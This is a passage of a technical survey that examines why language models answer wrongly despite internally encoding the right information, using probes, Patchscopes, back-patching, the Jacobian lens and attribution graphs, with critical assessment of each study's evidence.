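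The effect of thinking is better evidence because the four questions stay the same. Anyone can also use thinking as a repair. Across the 13 models, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, although some of the recovered answers may come from reasoning or a good guess.

### Beliefs and moves in games

In a game, we can determine exactly which action is best given a player's beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves, and the model has to infer the opponent's strategy.

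The researchers trained linear probes to read the opponent's strategy and other hidden facts from the activations just before each move. They also asked the models about the same facts directly. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word in a social deduction game, for which they could not train an ordinary probe.

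Each model would have earned more in about 95% of 1,000 games if it had chosen the best action given its decoded belief. For Llama, acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Llama's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

Steering along the probe's direction had a modest effect. In about 70% of trials in this game, compared with 50% expected by chance, it moved the models' choices toward those they made when the belief was true. For gpt-oss in a version of poker, the rate was around chance.

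Sobotka and colleagues argue that their payoff calculation would hold even if steering was weak only because the probe had found one part of whatever governs the move, making it a poor direction to steer along. The calculation involves no steering, and the information available at the moment of choice would have supported better play whatever the model was actually using. They add that every component that reads the residual stream begins with a linear operation, so the model can easily access information that a linear probe can find. To check that the probes were not doing the inference themselves, they trained linear predictors on the raw game information in the prompt. These predictors did little better than chance at finding the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium strategies, while the probes did much better.

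The reply shows that the models play badly with the information they have, but it is weaker evidence about their internal beliefs. The payoff calculation depends on the opponent's strategy. This is the only quantity that the prompt-only predictor estimated almost as well as the probe did, because it is nearly the same as how often the opponent has played A. Anyone could count the opponent's past moves and choose the best response without looking inside the model.

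In many of the games, the best action doesn't depend on the model's belief about the opponent. In the researchers' example prompt, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are drawn at random, as they were here, half of games have one action that is always better. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to compare payoffs, and the 95% figure includes these games.

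Some of the errors had a simpler cause: the letter used to label each action. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A but much less when it was labeled B, and when the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter. The label was irrelevant to the choice but still influenced it, much as the question-and-answer layout did in Sandoval's account of the 9.11 error. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs. If the only problem had been that the belief failed to reach the decision, stating it in the prompt should have helped more.

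### Moves in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the mismatch between belief and action as a single number. In their experiment, gpt-oss 20B moves through a small maze that it receives as text, picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Probes estimate where the model represents itself as being and whether it has the key. A second model infers from its moves how much it values each position. The belief-action gap for a move $a$ is

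$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $\hat q$ is the decoded belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that the move leads to, and $g$ is its inferred value. Suppose the belief is 80% on one cell and 20% on another. Going up is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and going right is worth 0.2 and 1. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.36, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.44.

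Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when it had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. On positions that the probe had not seen in training, it identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

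The inferred values are a weak point in this argument. On new cases, they predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after it reasoned but only 29.2% before, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for each stage, so the two gaps are not quite comparable, and the smaller one may partly reflect a more accurate estimate of the agent's values. Three individual cases provide more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. In each, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked the way.

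The interventions gave a clearer result. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched in every case where it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

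Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a window of up to 12 tokens from which they could decode how settled the choice was. Steering there toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations in the window with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer.

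Okcu and colleagues note that the model may still use the information, since they tested only certain layers and kinds of edit. How settled a choice is also differs from which move it favors, so edits may not change the move even where a probe can read how settled the choice is. The choice itself can be easier to change. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), probes could decode whether a model was about to call an external tool, and steering could reverse that decision.

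## Multi-step questions and intermediate answers that arrive too late

Researchers have mainly used two-step questions to test whether a concept can form too late to be used. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call the intermediate entity, which the prompt doesn't name, the bridge entity.

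Some models answer questions about each of two facts correctly but fail the question that combines them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that in many such cases the model identifies the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in too late a layer. If the bridge entity is John Lennon, for example, the computation may already have passed the layers that hold the fact about his marriage by the time the activations represent him.

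"Hopping Too Late" tests six Llama and Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, on two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It builds 82,020 of these questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper drops this example if a model also answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", because the model could be guessing from part of the question. For each model, the paper then collects between 202 and 595 failures in which the model got both single steps right and the combined question wrong.

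### Reading the bridge entity with Patchscopes

To look for John Lennon in the activations, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method in which the model describes an activation in text. They ran the question and copied the activation at the last token of "Imagine". They then ran a second prompt, which begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", has similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x". They replaced the activation of "x" with the copied one and let the model continue. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the copied activation as encoding him.

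They found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, often even when the model's answer was wrong:

| Model (layers) | Decodable, right answers | Decodable, wrong answers | Average first layer, right | Average first layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
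| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The evidence that the bridge entity appears too late is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In four of the six models, it appeared only 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed runs than in successful ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Biran and colleagues also estimated when information travels from "Imagine" to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions. In Llama 3 8B, they first detected the transfer at layer 10.2 on average in successful runs, after the bridge entity had formed, and at layer 7.5 in failed runs, before it had formed. This gap is weaker evidence for a timing problem than it appears, because the two figures rest on different criteria. They counted a transfer in a successful run only if blocking attention made the answer wrong, but in a failed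 run they counted any change in the text, which probably makes a transfer easier to detect in early layers.

Patchscopes can also suggest that an activation represents an entity when it doesn't. Biran and colleagues paired every layer of the first run with every layer of the second and sampled three continuations for each pair. For a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 continuations per question, and a single one about John Lennon counted as a success. The copied activation also passes through the remaining layers of the second run. If it represents only the song, those layers might still supply the performer, and the model would then seem to have identified him earlier than it did.

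### Back-patching

If the bridge entity arrives too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Back-patching does this by running the same question twice. Researchers record the activation at one position in one layer during the first run, then insert it at the same position in an earlier layer during the second. The model continues from there, so the activation passes through some layers a second time.

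Back-patching at the last token of "Imagine" corrected 32% (Llama 2 13B) to 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the wrong answers. At the last token of the question, it corrected 36% to 62%. These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues tried the possible pairs of layers for each question and counted the answer as corrected if any pair produced the right one.

A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs. If each one had a 0.1% chance of hitting on the right answer by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is

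$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

The pairs aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the paper has no control that would show how much smaller. One control would be to back-patch activations from unrelated questions. Another would be to choose the best pair on half the questions and test it on the other half.

Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers. This follows from the same counting rule, since an answer counts as preserved if any of the hundreds of layer pairs leaves it unchanged, and moving an activation down by one layer may change very little. Using one fixed pair of layers might well make some correct answers wrong.

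Some evidence suggests that the repairs aren't just luck. In Llama 2 13B, repairs at the last token came mostly from moving activations from upper layers into lower ones, as the timing account predicts. The researchers say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs of layers work and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

### Too late or too weak

Besides changing the timing, back-patching may strengthen an activation by sending it through the same layers twice. A corrected answer could therefore mean that the representation of the bridge entity had been too weak rather than too late.

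*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) favors the second explanation for some failures of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It distinguishes occasional failures, where a model misses only some of the questions that lead to a given bridge entity, from consistent failures, where it misses all of them. For example, different questions might reach John Lennon through "Imagine" or another of his songs. Back-patching helped more with occasional failures. For consistent failures, copying the activation from the position where the bridge entity forms to the last token usually worked better. On this account, the entity does reach the last token in occasional failures, but its representation is too weak to start the second lookup.

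A model can also answer with the bridge entity itself, such as "John Lennon" when the question asks for his spouse. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found that information about the bridge entity in the upper layers can cause this error by raising that entity's probability as the answer. The paper describes its results as partly in line with the timing account.

An experiment could test whether the bridge entity appears too late or is represented too weakly by strengthening its representation at the layer where it first appears, without moving it to an earlier layer. If this corrected as many answers as back-patching did, there would be little reason to think timing was the problem.

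*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether models take the steps in order. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B's successful runs on four-step questions, the final answer first became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects one of those answers.

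This reversal is consistent with the earlier results on two-step questions, where Liu and colleagues also found that the bridge entity appeared before the answer (layer 4.6, against 10.1). Longer questions don't always show the reversal. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the first bridge entity still appeared about four layers before the answer to four-step questions. Shortcuts may also explain some of the reversal, because the end of a question often narrows down the answer. Liu and colleagues required only that the model answer each included question and all of its steps correctly, which doesn't rule out shortcuts.

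Liu and colleagues found that even when Llama 3 8B knew every step, it got 41% of two-step questions wrong and 59% of both three-step and four-step questions. In failed runs, entities from the later steps were harder to decode, which they attribute to weak recall. They interpret back-patching as restoring that recall. But their evidence for weak recall is a difference between failed and successful runs, and they didn't try to repair the failures by strengthening recall.

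### Facts that a model learned separately

The clearest support for a mismatch between layers comes from small models trained from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained an 8-layer model on all the facts and on 273,600 two-step questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of those questions.

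The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second step used a fact it had practiced in two-step form. If the second step used a held-out fact, its accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted, although it could answer questions about that fact alone. A held-out fact in the first step lowered accuracy much less.

The model represented the bridge entity, John Lennon, by layer 5 but still failed. Zhang and colleagues explain the failure by what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers "John Lennon's spouse", the lower layers find Yoko Ono and the upper layers only convert her representation into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up Lennon's spouse themselves. A two-step question requires them to do this lookup, because Lennon appears only at layer 5.

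The researchers tested this diagnosis with two repairs. In the first, they trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as activations instead of words. This training substantially improved the model's answers to the questions it had failed, even though it included no two-step questions. The test is specific because the training supplied the one skill that the model lacked according to the diagnosis.

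The second repair was a new model that runs the same four layers twice, so that information stored in the lower layers is available again in the second pass. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact was held out and 84% when both were. The corresponding figures were 79% and 66% on real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language. Both repairs reach the top rung of the ladder for diagnoses, but they don't show that large models fail for the same reason.

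*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes the problem to the link between the steps. Ordinary two-step training does not force a model to treat an entity it produces and the same entity in its input as identical. The paper's remedy is to add "zero-hop" examples to the training data, in which the input and the answer are the same entity.

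Larger models have failed in a similar way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models recalled the single facts perfectly, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance on two-step questions that combined separately learned facts. They assigned the right answer no more probability than a random one. This failure is too complete to be explained by intermediate answers that were weak or late in a few cases.

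More training can teach language models to reason through several steps without writing them out. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that models which learn such tasks look up the bridge entities layer by layer, so longer chains need more layers. They also found that the models need a lot of training data.

### The Jacobian lens

These studies mostly concern small or older models. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied silent steps in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" used the same tool.

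The lens estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, now or later in the text. Suppose someone nudges the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an activation's number before and after. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

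$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the list of numbers, $W_U$ turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over prompts helps separate a concept's general tendency to be spoken from its particular use in any one prompt. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, so the lens also gives separate directions for "spider" and "ant".

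A swap exchanges the strengths of two such directions and leaves the rest of the activation alone. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$,

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ (the pseudoinverse) reads off the two strengths, allowing for any overlap between the directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If "spider" is $(1,0,0)$, "ant" is $(0,1,0)$ and the activation is $(3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$, the strengths are 3 and 0.5, and the swap produces $(0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$. If the model then answers 6 legs instead of 8, its answer depended on the silent step.

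### Swapping a silent step

Gurnee and colleagues tried this on 50 two-step prompts, replacing the bridge concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might have worked because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", and so inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, which suggests that the model uses the bridge concept before it has the answer.

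An intermediate result can affect the answer in only a narrow range of layers, as an arithmetic prompt shows. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. With layer depth scaled from 0 to 100, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list at about layer 71, and the second, 42, about eight layers later. The researchers shifted the activation from "21" toward another number, one layer at a time. This changed the answer around layer 71 but not at earlier or later layers. A correct intermediate result that formed well after that point would presumably also have no effect, as the timing account requires.

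When swaps failed, the original concept was usually already weak in the lens. In a test of 192 swaps on questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, while number swaps never succeeded at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

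This analysis explains failed swaps, not the model's own mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 got nearly all of the two-step prompts right, leaving few failures to study. The prompts concern well-known facts that its training text may have combined many times, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures on invented facts. The swaps also turn right answers into wrong ones. To test whether a wrong answer came from a bridge concept arriving too late, researchers would need to take questions the model gets wrong and insert the correct bridge concept at various layers. If early insertion repaired the answer and late insertion didn't, timing would be a good explanation. Gurnee and colleagues report no such test.

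The lens is limited for such a test because it has only one direction per token. It has none for a name such as "John Lennon", which takes more than one token, and it shows "blackmail" only as "black". To cover words with several tokens, the researchers built a "template lens" from the average activations just before each of about 12,700 words would appear. Swapping the template lens's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, which is a problem when studying timing.

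The Jacobian lens's output is also nearly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the concepts are absent there or the lens misses them. In most of the models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity appeared in those layers. A researcher using the Jacobian lens could therefore conclude that a concept formed later than it did.

### What writing the steps down changes

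If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before answering, the name becomes part of its input. The second lookup can then start at the bottom layer and use every layer. All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well on two-step questions about the invented facts when they wrote out the steps. Biran and colleagues expected written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching.

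Writing out its working also makes a model less dependent on steps it doesn't write down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step prompts fell almost to zero. On the GSM8K word problems, removing these directions hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

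The success of written reasoning doesn't show whether the unwritten bridge entity was too late or too weak, because writing the name fixes both problems. But if the model correctly writes "John Lennon" and then names the wrong wife, lateness can't explain the error, because the second lookup had all the layers available. Written steps can also contain errors, but anyone can see which entity the model wrote without decoding an activation.

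## Tracing a single wrong answer through the model

Patchscopes and the Jacobian lens read one activation at a time. They can show that a model represents John Lennon at some layer, but not which earlier computations produced that representation or how much it contributed to the answer. An attribution graph estimates both for one output on one prompt. Researchers have used these graphs to look for errors in written calculations and to explain why a model outputs a made-up answer instead of "I don't know".

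### A readable substitute for a layer

An SAE describes an activation, but not how a layer computes its result. A transcoder takes the same input as a layer's MLP and learns to produce the same output, using only a few active features:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{m} = W_d z + b_d$$

The formulas are almost the same as for an SAE, except that $\hat{m}$ approximates what the MLP adds to the residual stream instead of reconstructing the input $h$. Each feature therefore reads from one direction and writes to another. For example, a multiplication feature might respond to an asterisk between two numbers and make the word "Multiply" more likely.

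In the simplest design, every layer has its own transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. This simplifies the graphs, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which is a rather poor copy. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59%.

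To trace a particular answer, researchers therefore correct the replacement for that prompt. At each layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

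### Working backward from the output

With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the nodes before it. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target. The algorithm starts at the output token and calculates the contribution of every earlier node to that token's score. It then does the same for the features that contributed, and continues until it reaches the words of the prompt.

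Here is an invented example for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Target | Source | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" output | "Texas" feature | 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 |
| "Austin" output | "capital" feature | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Austin" output | Error node | | 0.5 |
| "Texas" feature | "Dallas" feature | 2 × 1.25 | 2.5 |
| "Texas" feature | Error node | | 0.5 |

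The score for "Austin" is 6, and 4.5 of it comes through "Texas". Since "Dallas" supplies 2.5 of the 3 units of "Texas", it contributes 4.5 × 2.5/3 = 3.75 to the final score. The error nodes contribute 0.5 directly and 0.75 through "Texas", so the graph leaves 1.25 of the 6 points unexplained.

Researchers call the explained share, here 4.75/6 or 0.79, the replacement score. The score here is close to the 0.8 that *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports as typical for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

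Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the explained behavior by 20%. The remaining graph still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand and give each group a name such as "Texas".

### What a graph can miss

The cause of a wrong answer may lie in the error nodes, which have no labels. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights, then built graphs with the transcoder trained before the edit. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 at the median on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about neighboring facts. An old transcoder may therefore be least reliable for the facts that a developer has just corrected.

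A graph also shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. If a model answered wrongly because it attended to the wrong name, the graph would not show what led it to that name. A later method, published in Anthropic's interpretability research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, does show this, and researchers have used it to confirm some hypotheses that the original graphs could not test.

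A more basic problem is that two different mechanisms can produce the same output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, by favoring years after the prompt's starting year. In Goodfire's replication, some of the most influential transcoder features simply favored large numbers. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. The features were relevant to the task, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons, which gives some reason for concern about the replacement model.

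Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the original model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### Detecting wrong steps in a calculation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to detect mistakes automatically. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which solved problems in written steps, and their method has four stages:

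1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.
2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each written step.
3. Prune the graph and reduce it to a fixed list of statistics, such as the number of active features, their average strength, the layers they come from and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier on these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

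The problems were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. For the first two, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a computer program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's judgment. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

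| Task | Steps | Share wrong | AUROC, graph statistics | AUROC, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.7587 | 0.5881 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.9247 | 0.7645 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.7017 | 0.6255 |

Graph statistics did best on all three tasks. The arithmetic result held when the researchers compared only problems with the same number of operations, so the difficulty of longer problems does not fully explain it.

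Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the classifier would produce many false alarms, because wrong steps are so rare. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps, or 32 false alarms for every error caught. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool rather than a practical checker, partly because building a graph for every step takes a lot of computing.

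Probes on the raw activations scored only between 0.53 and 0.56. This is surprising, since the graphs come from the same activations, and raw activations did as well as features in the GPT-2 audit. But each probe used only one layer, while the graph statistics cover all of them, so a probe on all layers together would be a fairer comparison.

When the graph is built matters more for diagnosis than for detection. At the last token of "7 * 14 = 98", the model has already written the wrong step, so the graph describes what it does next, and some of the signal could be a consequence of the error. Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the error. The AUROC fell to 0.86 for arithmetic and stayed at 0.70 for GSM8K, so much of the signal is present before the error.

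The signs of an error differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.5704 on GSM8K, below the 0.6255 of a method that needs no training and uses only the model's output scores. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.5511 on arithmetic, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 0.4437 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as the classifiers trained on each task alone, so one classifier can learn several sets of signs, but it needs examples from each task.

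### Two repaired calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct two errors. In the first, Llama had to evaluate

$$7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7) = 7 \times (14 + 7) = 7 \times 21 = 147$$

The model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the statistics that influenced it most pointed to an unusually strong feature in a late layer. This was last-layer feature 91,814, which the researchers associated with multiplication. When they went back to just before the mistake and held the feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147.

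The second error called for the opposite change. Given −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly computed 41 inside the parentheses, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it had failed to read the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they amplified a multiplication feature just before the wrong step, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

Both interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, but the two cases were selected from roughly 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps in the dataset. The paper gives no success rate, so the same procedure may have failed on many other errors. It also has no control that silences or amplifies a random feature of similar strength, and no test of how the same edits affect steps that were already correct.

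Llama wrote the original solutions, but the researchers analyzed them in a replacement model, which has transcoders in place of Llama's MLPs. They don't report how accurate the replacement model is at arithmetic. Replacing the MLPs could itself change a step, so the repairs need a comparison run with the transcoders in place and no feature altered. If the model already wrote 14 + 7 = 21 in that run, then silencing the multiplication feature didn't fix the error.

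Even if the first repair passed all these checks, it would explain little about the mistake. No layers follow the last one, so a feature there can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Silencing this feature probably made "Multiply" less likely at the start of the step, so the model chose "Add" instead. Forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point might have had the same effect. A more useful diagnosis would explain why the model was about to multiply before it had finished the parentheses. To find that out, the researchers would have to follow the graph back from feature 91,814 to earlier layers.

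In both cases, the researchers also used the correct solution to decide what to change. Multiplication was too strong in one problem and too weak in the other, and they could not determine which it was just from the classifier labeling a step as wrong.

### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have used named features to explain invented answers more fully. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They used SAEs rather than transcoders, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

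They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature $j$ by how much more often it was active on the last token of known names than of unknown ones:

$$s_j = \frac{\text{known names with } j \text{ active}}{\text{all known names}} - \frac{\text{unknown names with } j \text{ active}}{\text{all unknown names}}$$

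Reversing the subtraction gives the score for an "unknown" feature. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that perfectly separated known films from unknown ones but didn't separate cities at all would therefore score zero.

In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting "known" feature responds to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature responds to altered names such as Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Across ordinary text, the correlation between the features' strength and the predictability of the token was at most 0.07 in all the models tested. This suggests that the difference isn't explained by familiar names being easier to predict from their first few letters.

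Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, far more often than strengthening random features did. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The SAEs came from the base model, so the chat training that taught Gemma to decline seems to have reused a distinction the model already made.

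A possible mechanism involves attention heads that fetch facts about a name, such as a player's team, and carry them to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the model knew it. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was significantly larger than when strengthening 9 of 10 random features, but in Gemma 2 9B it was larger than for only 1 of 10. The second-best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 9B caused a larger drop than 9 of 10 random features.

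These experiments show that recognition affects whether a model answers, but steering everything toward "unknown" is not a useful correction because it also made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player. A useful correction would have to increase refusals only for unknown names. The steering also had to be large, about twice the overall size of the activation. In one example, the model invented a German birthplace for a player called Leo Barnhorst. With moderate steering, it said it had no such information, but with stronger steering it again identified him confidently, this time as a soccer player.

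### When a familiar name suppresses "can't answer"

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for the same kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the plain sentence about Michael Batkin with "pickleball", but in a chat it declines to say which sport he plays. In the graph, this default refusal comes from features that respond to the chat format in general and activate the "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features strengthen the refusal. For Michael Jordan, features for a known name and a known answer suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

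To test the graph, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Several of these features were also active when the model named the wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. They were inactive for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, and the model declined to answer. Activating them made the model give a false answer about him too.

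Inhibiting the "known" features in the Karpathy prompt only partly fixed the error, because the model then refused to answer instead of giving a correct title. Lindsey and colleagues generally had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although their account suggests it should have helped. They conclude that the graph captures only part of the mechanism. They describe these effects for individual prompts and don't give success rates.

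Results from other models only partly support this account. If "known" features suppress a default refusal, strengthening them should reduce refusals. This had only a slight effect in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce refusals at all in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama refused most questions about unknown names, which left plenty of room for a drop. The "unknown" feature had the expected effect in both models. Perhaps these models refuse because something marks a name as unknown, rather than because nothing marks it as known.

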